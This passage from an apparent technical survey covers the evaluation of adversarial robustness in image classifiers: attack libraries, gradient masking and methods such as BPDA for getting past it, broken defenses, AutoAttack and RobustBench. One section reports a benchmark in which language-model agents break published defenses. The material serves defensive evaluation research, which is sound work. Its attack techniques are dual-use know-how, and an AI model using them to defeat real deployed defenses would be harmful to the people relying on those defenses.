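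Auto-ART's check for gradient masking is less convincing. It flags a network if the average length of its input gradient exceeds 0.1, although masking often makes gradients vanish. A network with zero gradients everywhere would pass. The two networks it flagged were the two least robust of the ten.

### Running an evaluation

The steps are much the same in any of these libraries, for example when a tester measures the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

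1. Load the network and switch it to test mode, which turns off features used only in training, such as randomly disabling parts of the network. Wrap it in the library's model object, through which the attacks request scores and gradients.
2. Tell the wrapper that valid pixel values run from 0 to 1, and put any preprocessing inside it. Measure clean accuracy and compare it with the published figure. A mismatch usually means that the preprocessing is wrong.
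3. Choose the attack, norm and budget. For PGD, also choose the step size and the number of steps, for instance 100 steps of 2/255.
4. Run the attack on the test images with their true labels.
5. Check that every value in the altered images is between 0 and 1 and within 8/255 of the original. Then run the altered images through the network again and count the correct answers.

Preprocessing mistakes are easy to miss and can make a network look more robust than it is. Many networks expect normalized images, which are made by subtracting the average from each pixel value and dividing the result by a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the tester normalizes the images before passing them to the library, the attack applies its budget to the normalized values. A change of 8/255 in a normalized value is a change of only 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255 in the original image, which is a quarter of the intended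 budget.

Testers can also go wrong by copying sample code. The example in Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)* guide runs FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on 32-by-32-pixel colour images. That budget is common for MNIST digits but more than nine times the usual one for CIFAR-10. The example also sets no range for the pixel values, so the attack can produce values below 0 or above 1.

Running an attack at several perturbation budgets exposes many errors. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the success rate should not fall as the budget grows. With no limit on the budget, the success rate should reach 100%. If it doesn't, the code is faulty or the tester has set up the attack badly.

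### An early warning from DeepSec

DeepSec, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented at a leading security conference in 2019, showed how badly a large comparison can go wrong. Its developers reimplemented many published attacks and defenses to compare them in one system. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, checked four of the attacks and one defense and found at least one significant flaw in each.

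DeepSec's attacks were much too weak. Its FGSM fooled an MNIST network on 30.4% of images with a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's version fooled the same network on 66%. Another attack, JSMA, succeeded 76% of the time in DeepSec and 95% in CleverHans. CleverHans already had working versions of all the code Carlini examined, but the DeepSec team had not compared their own versions with them.

Correct code would not have rescued the results, because DeepSec made its adversarial examples on undefended networks and then showed them to the defended ones. This measures transfer, although the DeepSec paper described the tests as white-box. Carlini also found several errors in how the team calculated and compared its results:

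- The team averaged results over different attacks and norms. A real attacker would use whichever attack works best.
- It tested each defense only on images that had fooled the undefended network. One attack's success rate of 39% came from 134 images and another's 16.3% from 1,000. Counted over all 1,000 images, the first attack succeeded on only about 5%, so the apparently stronger attack was the weaker one.
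- It gave no measure of random variation. When Carlini ran DeepSec's FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is larger than many of the differences between attacks.
- It reported a lower success rate on MNIST with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which should have alerted the team to a problem.

### How AttackBench compares attacks

AttackBench (Cinà et al., AAAI 2025) tests the attack code itself. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from the six libraries above and from the attacks' original developers, against five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. They report 815 experiments, but the runs they list by norm and dataset add up to 650.

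A wrapper around the network counted each attack's queries. Once an attack reached the limit of 2,000 per image, the wrapper returned only correct answers and zero gradients, so the attack could finish without crashing but could not improve. The wrapper also saved the best adversarial example found, because some libraries return only the last one tried. Cinà and colleagues kept almost all the default settings but shortened the Carlini-Wagner attack to fit the limit.

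They score each attack by its optimality, which measures how close its perturbations come to the smallest ones that any attack in the benchmark found:

optimality = (c · ε₀ − A) / (c · ε₀ − A*)

Here, c is the network's clean accuracy and A is the area under the attack's robustness curve. A* is the area under the combined curve, which uses the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Both areas run from a budget of zero to ε₀, the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero.

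The five images from the start of this report have smallest perturbations of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is 80% and ε₀ is 10, so c · ε₀ is 8. The area under the curve equals the average distance, so A* is 20/5 = 4. If another attack finds distances of 0, 2, 5, 6 and 12, the 12 counts as 10 because the curve stops at ε₀, so A is 23/5 = 4.6. The attack's optimality is then (8 − 4.6) / (8 − 4) = 85%. An attack that finds the smallest perturbation for every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores zero.

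The final score is the average over the networks for each dataset. The table gives the leading attack for each norm.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | Score | ImageNet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | Auto-PGD (ℓ1 version) | 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, tied with Auto-PGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD (targeted) | 97.6% | Auto-PGD (targeted) | 99.2% |

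Only ℓ0 has a clear winner, where the runner-up, FMN, scored 85.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.5% on ImageNet. For the other norms, the leader was never more than 2.3 points ahead, so speed may matter more than rank. For example, PDPGD scored 97.3% under ℓ1 on ImageNet and ran about three times as fast as Auto-PGD.

The averages can also hide failures on particular networks. Under ℓ2, the ALMA attack scored 98.4% on a strong adversarially trained network, ahead of every other attack, but only 37.6% on the network with obscured gradients. No attack averaged 100% for any norm, so a tester will find smaller perturbations by combining several attacks than with any one alone.

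Some members of the AttackBench team were ranking their own work. They had helped develop σ-zero and DDN, and Rony and Ben Ayed wrote Adversarial Library. But the benchmark's code is public, so other researchers can check the rankings.

### Why the same attack gives different results

The most striking difference between libraries was for Auto-PGD under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, where the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this gap to the default number of random starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original.

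Extra starting points normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the queries. AttackBench's search needs up to ten runs of Auto-PGD, each at a different budget. If each starting point takes 200 queries, five starts per budget leave enough queries for only two budgets. The ℓ1 search also begins at a budget of 10, which is more than any image needs on the undefended network, so a search that stops early returns a distance that is much too large. This may be why ART did better under ℓ∞, where the search begins at 1/255 and ART's Auto-PGD scored 77.5%.

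ART's default of five starts therefore suits this benchmark poorly, but it isn't necessarily a fault, since a tester who runs Auto-PGD at one budget with no query limit could well benefit from the extra starts. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the 90.9% comes from a version of Auto-PGD designed specially for ℓ1. Adversarial Library's general version averaged about 81% on the same networks, which still leaves a large gap. Cinà and colleagues do not report running ART with a single start, which would have tested their explanation.

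There was a similar gap on ImageNet, where the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% under ℓ∞ and Adversarial Library's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses the cross-entropy loss by default, while Adversarial Library uses the DLR loss. DLR is usually the better choice, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 results are also inconsistent. The original is listed at 36.2% on ImageNet in the text, but the ranking places it among the versions that performed about as well as Adversarial Library's, which scored 95.9%.

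Other problems are bugs. The original version of BB, a minimum-norm attack, crashes if any of its starting images is still correctly classified. DeepFool in Torchattacks and the ℓ0 version of FMN in Foolbox can both crash by indexing past the end of a list. Some versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack and of FAB, another minimum-norm attack, waste queries by computing the gradients of two class scores in separate backward passes, when one pass over their difference would be enough.

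A fault that doesn't cause a crash is more dangerous than one that does, because the tester still gets a result. When AttackBench ran Torchattacks' Auto-PGD on batches of CIFAR-10 images, it recorded one forward pass per image and no backward passes. The attack was reported as successful on 5.2% of images for the undefended network, exactly the share the network already got wrong. A tester who trusted this result would conclude that a network with no defense was almost perfectly robust. When Cinà and colleagues ran the same code on one image at a time, it performed as well as the original. AttackBench also scored the failed ℓ2 run incorrectly, giving it an optimality of 66% when the formula should give zero.

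No library was best for every attack. Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, PGD under ℓ2 scored 83.0% in Torchattacks, 82.4% in ART and 79.7% in Foolbox, but only 54.7% in Adversarial Library, even though that library's Auto-PGD was excellent. Older code can also perform well. CleverHans's version of the Carlini-Wagner attack averaged 78.3%, not far below Adversarial Library's 81.8%.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that a certification based on a weak attack could be invalid, and advises testers to check an implementation before relying on it. One check is to run the same attack from two libraries on a few hundred images, with the same loss, number of starts and query limit. If one version finds much larger perturbations, the tester should work out why before using its results.

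## Defenses that only appear robust

Even correct attack code fails if the defended network's gradients are useless, a problem called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient cannot find them, so the measured robust accuracy is too high.

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network classifies the image. Raising a value from 0.66 to 0.67 has no effect, because both round to 0.7. The slope is zero, so PGD does not change the image. But raising a value from 0.64 to 0.66 changes the rounded value from 0.6 to 0.7, five times the attacker's change.

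### How attackers get around masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identifies three causes of gradient masking and a way to bypass each. The causes are operations with no useful gradient, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode.

Rounding and JPEG compression have no useful slope, but an attacker can get past them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real defense on the forward pass, then replaces the rounding or compression step on the backward pass with a smooth function that has similar outputs. Rounding changes each value only slightly, so its replacement can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Suppose the defense rounds to one decimal place, a pixel is at 0.64, and the loss rises with the rounded value. BPDA applies that slope directly to the pixel,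 so PGD with steps of 0.008 moves it to 0.648 and then to 0.656, which rounds to 0.7. Because the slopes are approximate, the attack often needs extra steps. Using the smooth function on both passes works much worse, since the attack then searches for errors in a different network.

Some defenses resize the image at random or switch off random parts of the network, so a gradient from one run describes only that run. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation that they also use for printed patterns. If four runs give gradients of +3, −1, −2 and +2 for one pixel, the average is +0.5, so the attacker raises the pixel's value. The developers of one resizing defense had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

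Gradients vanish or explode when a defense runs a network many times in a row, for example to repair an image before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of many slopes. Fifty slopes of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty slopes of 2 to about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the repair by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces only such images, and searches over z.

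Gradients can also vanish in the loss itself, as they do when the cat photograph's scores are 1,000 times larger. Changing the loss fixes this. Defensive distillation, an early defense, produces networks with this problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated the defense's original test on 100 images in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) and measured a robust accuracy of 95%. When they computed the loss from the raw scores instead of the probabilities, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

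### Nine defenses from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on the defenses in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients. The attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partially.

| Defense | How it works | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
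|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a string of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | drops pixels and fills them in, or rebuilds the image from patches of other images | ImageNet | 0% |
| Random resizing | resizes and pads the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags images whose distances to their neighbours look unusual | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
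| PixelDefend | moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with one from a generator | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | also trains on another network's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Some of the original accuracy figures were much higher: 46% for PixelDefend and over 60% for the best input transformations. Only the two kinds of adversarial training performed about as well as originally reported.

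Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. The encoding's developers reported 50% accuracy under attack with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added, both at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The new attack reduced these figures to 0% and 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding achieved about 50%. The developers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

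### Thirteen defenses from 2020

Developers then began to test their defenses more carefully. Almost none used adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and still defeated all of them, at least in part. The attacks needed no new techniques, and the developers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

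The table shows six of these defenses on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255.

| Defense | How it works | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | keeps only the largest outputs of each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines many yes-or-no classifiers | 57% | under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | trains the network with a different loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
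| Mixup inference | blends the image with random other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | deletes random pixels and reconstructs them | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |

The last three defenses kept some robustness, but little of it came from their new ideas. The network behind Mixup inference was already 42.5% accurate under attack without the blending. The network design used in ME-Net achieves over 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net made it less robust.

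Many of the original attacks failed because they optimized the wrong objective. In asymmetrical adversarial training, the classifier chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The developers attacked it by trying to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the detectors give 4 for cat, the correct class, and 3 for dog. Raising both by 2 increases the attack's objective from 3 to 5, but the classifier still chooses cat. Tramèr and colleagues instead raised one wrong class's score relative to the highest score among all the other classes, including the correct one, and repeated this for every wrong class.

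"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that no fixed tool can replace an attack designed for the particular defense, since someone can always build a weak defense that stops a known attack. For example, AutoAttack only partly defeated two defenses that the paper's own attacks broke completely.

Defenses have continued to fail in this way. Talluri gives the example of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean images. It appeared robust until other researchers computed its gradients correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no current defense satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the slow progress to careless evaluations.

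### From 48% to 0% on one defense

Ensemble Diversity, another of the thirteen, trains several networks together so that they assign different probabilities to the incorrect classes. Its developers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget.

Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the design that would mask gradients, but two of the published results looked odd. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8%). PGD was also less effective from random starting points than from the original image, although random starts usually help.

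The likely explanation was that the attacks had stopped too early. They took ten steps of one tenth of the budget, so no pixel could move by more than the budget in total. A pixel that started at the lower edge of its range could only get back to its original value. The researchers changed the attack bit by bit:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
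| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| BB attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeated BB attacks | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no further difference. BB helped because it starts from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. The developers had also tried several attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD and failed for the same reason.

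### Warning signs

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list the first five of these signs, and Tramèr and colleagues add the last:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
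- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reduce accuracy to 0%.
- An attack adapted to the defense does no better than one that ignores it.

A black-box attack was more effective than a white-box attack against thermometer encoding, which is a sign that a defense only appears robust. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

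Developers can also misread signs that an attack is failing. The paper on error-correcting codes reported an accuracy of nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn any image plain grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing. The developers instead took the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. The attack had failed because a series of exponentials and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations and using a margin loss reduced accuracy at the usual budget from 57% to under 20%. Targeting each wrong class and restarting the attack five times reduced accuracy to below 5%.

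A defense can also fail without any clear sign. The Odds are Odd, a detector tested in the 2020 study, checks whether a network's scores change unusually when noise is added to the image. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered images until their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector then caught at most 17% of attacks, and it caught none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

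### Turning the signs into automatic checks

Pintor and colleagues wrote six checks that a program can run during an evaluation, each with a suggested remedy.

| Check | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | average over random changes |
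| Silent success | the attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that is not one | return the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | the image fools the simplified network that the attack works on, but not the defended one | include the whole defense in the attack |
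| Unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with an unlimited budget | change the loss |

For example, if the loss improves by 4 in total and 0.2 of that comes in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5% of the improvement, so the attack should continue. Silent success was a common fault, which at the time affected PGD in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

Following the remedies reduced the measured accuracy under attack of Ensemble Diversity from 48% to 0%, of random input transformations from 32% to 0%, and of k-Winners Take All from 67% to 9%. Two checks still gave warnings for k-Winners Take All, so a stronger attack seemed possible. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of two versions of this defense to almost zero by averaging over 20,000 random changes per step instead of 2,000. The checks gave no warnings for two soundly evaluated networks, an ordinary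 one with 0% accuracy under attack and an adversarially trained one with 48%.

The unconstrained check also gave warnings for five networks from RobustBench. Even with an unlimited budget, Auto-PGD failed on two to five of the ten images tested for each network. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not go on to find attacks that lowered the scores.

The checks detect only known faults, and a person still has to design the new loss or adapt the attack. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged by Auto-ART had masked gradients. That figure accounts for false alarms but not for masked networks that the tool misses.

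### Training that masks gradients by accident

Gradient masking can also appear in a network whose developers used a standard training method. TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its perturbed version. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, a paper presented at ICLR 2025, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds gave very different results:

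| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A developer who used PGD to compare the runs would choose the unstable one, which is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was far more effective than PGD on this network, a clear sign of gradient masking.

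Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least 8 points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With these settings, including training batches of 256 images, 7 of 10 runs were unstable. All 10 were unstable with batches of 128, and none were with batches of 512. When the penalty weight was doubled, at most 1 in 10 runs was unstable at each batch size.

Their explanation is that the network learns to defeat the attack used in training. That attack looks for a perturbation that changes the outputs, and training penalizes those changes. The network can lower the penalty by making such perturbations hard to find with gradients. In some unstable runs, the network even became more accurate on perturbed training images than on unaltered ones.

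To detect the problem during training, they use a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

FOSC(x′) = the maximum of (x + δ − x′) · ∇L(x′) over all δ within the budget

FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise if the slopes at x′ stayed the same. For the two-pixel image used earlier to compare FGSM and PGD, with the negative margin as the loss, FOSC is 0.5 at the start and 0 at the worst point, (1, −1). A high value after many steps means the attack has not converged. However, FOSC is also 0 at (0, 1), where PGD got stuck without finding an error, so a low value does not prove that the attack worked.

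Some unstable runs recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues recommend changing the settings, retraining, or adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC passes a threshold.

### Language-model agents that break defenses

Designing an attack for each defense takes expert time, so researchers have tested whether AI agents can do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, ICML 2025) is a benchmark that tests this on published defenses. According to the March 2025 preprint, it contains 51 implementations from research code and 24 from a self-study course that rewrote published defenses to make them easy to analyse. The team started from over 600,000 papers and found 211 suitable defense papers with code, but could get the code running for only 46.

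An agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to produce adversarial examples within the usual perturbation budget. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy on those examples falls below half its clean accuracy. A network with a clean accuracy of 80% would count as broken at 39%, which is a much easier target than 0%. A robust network might never fall below the threshold, so a perfect score may be impossible for the agent.

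| Agent | Exercise defenses broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents, conference version | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4, conference version | 79% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preprint | 54% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both versions | 75% | 13% |

The agents in the preprint worked in four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and try a multi-step attack. Of the 51 research defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. In 29 of its 40 failures, it never obtained a usable gradient. Old code was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

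All these models have long been superseded, and the benchmark's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because so many failures came from ordinary programming problems, the figures probably understate what current agents can do. In related work on language models, an agent described in *Claudini* (2026) devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mainly by recombining known ideas.

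## AutoAttack, RobustBench and the limits of a single score

Adaptive attacks take experts time to design, and two experts may design different ones, so the results are hard to compare. Researchers therefore also use a test that runs the same way on every network. Since 2020 that test has usually been AutoAttack, and RobustBench publishes the scores. A proposal from July 2026 would replace the single score with a robustness curve.

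### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail on different networks. They run in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss makes one run of 100 iterations, aimed at any wrong class.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss makes a run of 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes, the ones with the highest scores on the unaltered image.
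3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, makes a run of 100 iterations for each of the same nine classes. It treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat, moves towards the nearest point on it and blends the result with the original image.
4. Square Attack makes one run of up to 5,000 queries, using only the network's scores.

Targeted Auto-PGD aims at nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. On 35 of 36 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, Croce and Hein found more adversarial examples with it than with an untargeted version that had five random starts. The targeted version lowered robust accuracy by up to 12.5 points more.

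Aiming at one class requires a small change to the DLR loss, which divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the cat photograph's scores are 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for frog and 0 for truck, and the target is frog. Replacing the highest wrong score with frog's would give −(4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = −1. Frog is itself the third-highest class, so raising its score a little would leave the loss at −1 and the attack would have no slope to follow. Croce and Hein therefore average the third- and fourth-highest scores in the denominator:

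targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class and z_t is the score of the target class. The loss for frog is now −3 / 3.5 ≈ −0.86, and it rises to −2 / 3 ≈ −0.67 if frog's score increases to 2.

### Why AutoAttack drops broken images

An image counts against the network as soon as one attack succeeds on it, so AutoAttack runs each later attack only on the images that have survived so far. Croce and colleagues show this in a sample run of a shortened version of the test on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 19 of those, which reduced accuracy from 92% to 54%. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss then attacked the remaining 27 and succeeded on one more, bringing accuracy to 52%. Foolbox's ordinary PGD had reduced accuracy only to 58% on the same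 images.

Dropping images also means that robust networks take more computation to test. In *Less is more* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the attack success rate and the average number of queries per image for an adversarially trained network and one with masked gradients.

| Attacks run so far | Robust network: success | Queries | Masked network: success | Queries |
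|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 65.6% | 142 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 76.7% | 610 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 76.7% | 1,210 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.3% | 1,766 |

On the robust network, Square Attack used its full 5,000 queries on each of the 67.8% of test images that survived, or about 3,390 per test image, and broke none of them. The two versions of Auto-PGD alone would have produced the same score with about a fifth of the queries. Melis and colleagues found much the same on two other adversarially trained networks and question whether the rest of the test is worth the computation. But on the masked network, Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by almost 10 points. A tester often doesn't know in advance whether a defense masks gradients, so leaving out Square Attack is safe only for networks that someone has already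 examined.

### Why it has no settings to tune

The tester supplies a network, a norm and a perturbation budget, and AutoAttack sets everything else. With ordinary PGD, the tester must also choose a step size, a loss, a number of steps and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein noticed that even developers who tried to follow published guidelines often chose these settings poorly. They wanted a test whose result did not depend on the skill or patience of the person running it.

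AutoAttack was run with the same settings on 49 networks from recent papers, and for 48 of them it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that required much more computation.

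The next table shows the robust accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack separately and under all four together. The budget is 8/255, except for k-winners-take-all, where it is 0.031.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
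| Training with a substitute for cross-entropy | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy almost completely failed on the network with the substitute loss, even though that network has no robustness. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-winners-take-all, so accuracy under that attack stayed at the clean value of 79.28%. The combined score can be lower than the score from any single attack because the attacks succeed on different images.

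Croce and Hein also made a version of AutoAttack for networks that behave randomly. It averages 20 gradient calculations at each step and leaves out FAB, because the images FAB produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the network can make it classify them correctly again. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

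### How much a weaker test flatters a network

Reznik and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper compares robust classifiers with people, give results for 21 robust ImageNet networks under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. Both tests used a budget of 4/255 and the same 1,000 images. Four of the networks illustrate the range:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
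| WideResNet-50-2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD overstated the robust accuracy of WideResNet-50-2 by 6 points, the most of any network on the list. The average overstatement across all 21 networks was 2.9 points, and the smallest was 1.1. Someone relying on PGD would choose WideResNet-50-2 over XCiT-S12, although XCiT-S12 has the higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

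Such reversals were uncommon. For 17 of the networks, the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of 0.994, where 1 means an identical order. PGD may be good enough to compare networks that are known to have sound gradients, though it overestimates the robustness of each. Relying on it is much riskier for a new defense, as the 89.48% in the earlier table shows, even though that figure came from a better version of PGD.

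### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench limits its rankings to networks on which AutoAttack is likely to work. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values.
- Classifiers that behave randomly. They may label the same image differently on different runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
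- Classifiers that run an optimization loop for every image, for example to repair it first. Computing a gradient through the loop is very slow or impossible.

Croce and colleagues argue that these features usually obstruct attacks without making a network much more robust. They admit that the rules may bias the ranking, and they plan to relax them when someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses.

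A new entry also needs a public paper. To have the entry verified, its developers must give the organizers the trained network, though they need not make the network public. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. Developers who withhold the network can submit their own AutoAttack result, but RobustBench marks it as unverified and may later remove it.

RobustBench has rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It has separate rankings for common corruptions such as fog and blur. These involve no attacker, so the score is the average accuracy over corruption types and strengths instead of the worst case.

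RobustBench also distributes many of the networks ready to use. Before that, developers mostly tested new attacks on the same two networks for each dataset. On one of these, the best attack led the next best by only 0.03 points, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become specialized to that network.

### Why there are two columns of robust accuracy

For each network, RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest result from AutoAttack or any other attack reported to the organizers. It ranks networks by the best known figure. In April 2026, the two figures were identical for 83 of the 99 entries in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ table and differed by at most 0.13 points for another 11. A network with identical figures may still be less robust than they suggest, because perhaps nobody has tried an adaptive attack on it.

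The largest difference is for k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack had reduced its accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of this reduction, although a black-box attack should not do better than white-box ones. They ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Even this may be too high, given how completely an adaptive attack broke another version of the defense.

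This case led them to add a warning to AutoAttack. The warning appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. RobustBench also shows it for a network that contains a neural ODE, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when testers added adversarial examples made on the network it was built from. The AutoAttack figure would have put it fifth in the table instead of sixteenth.

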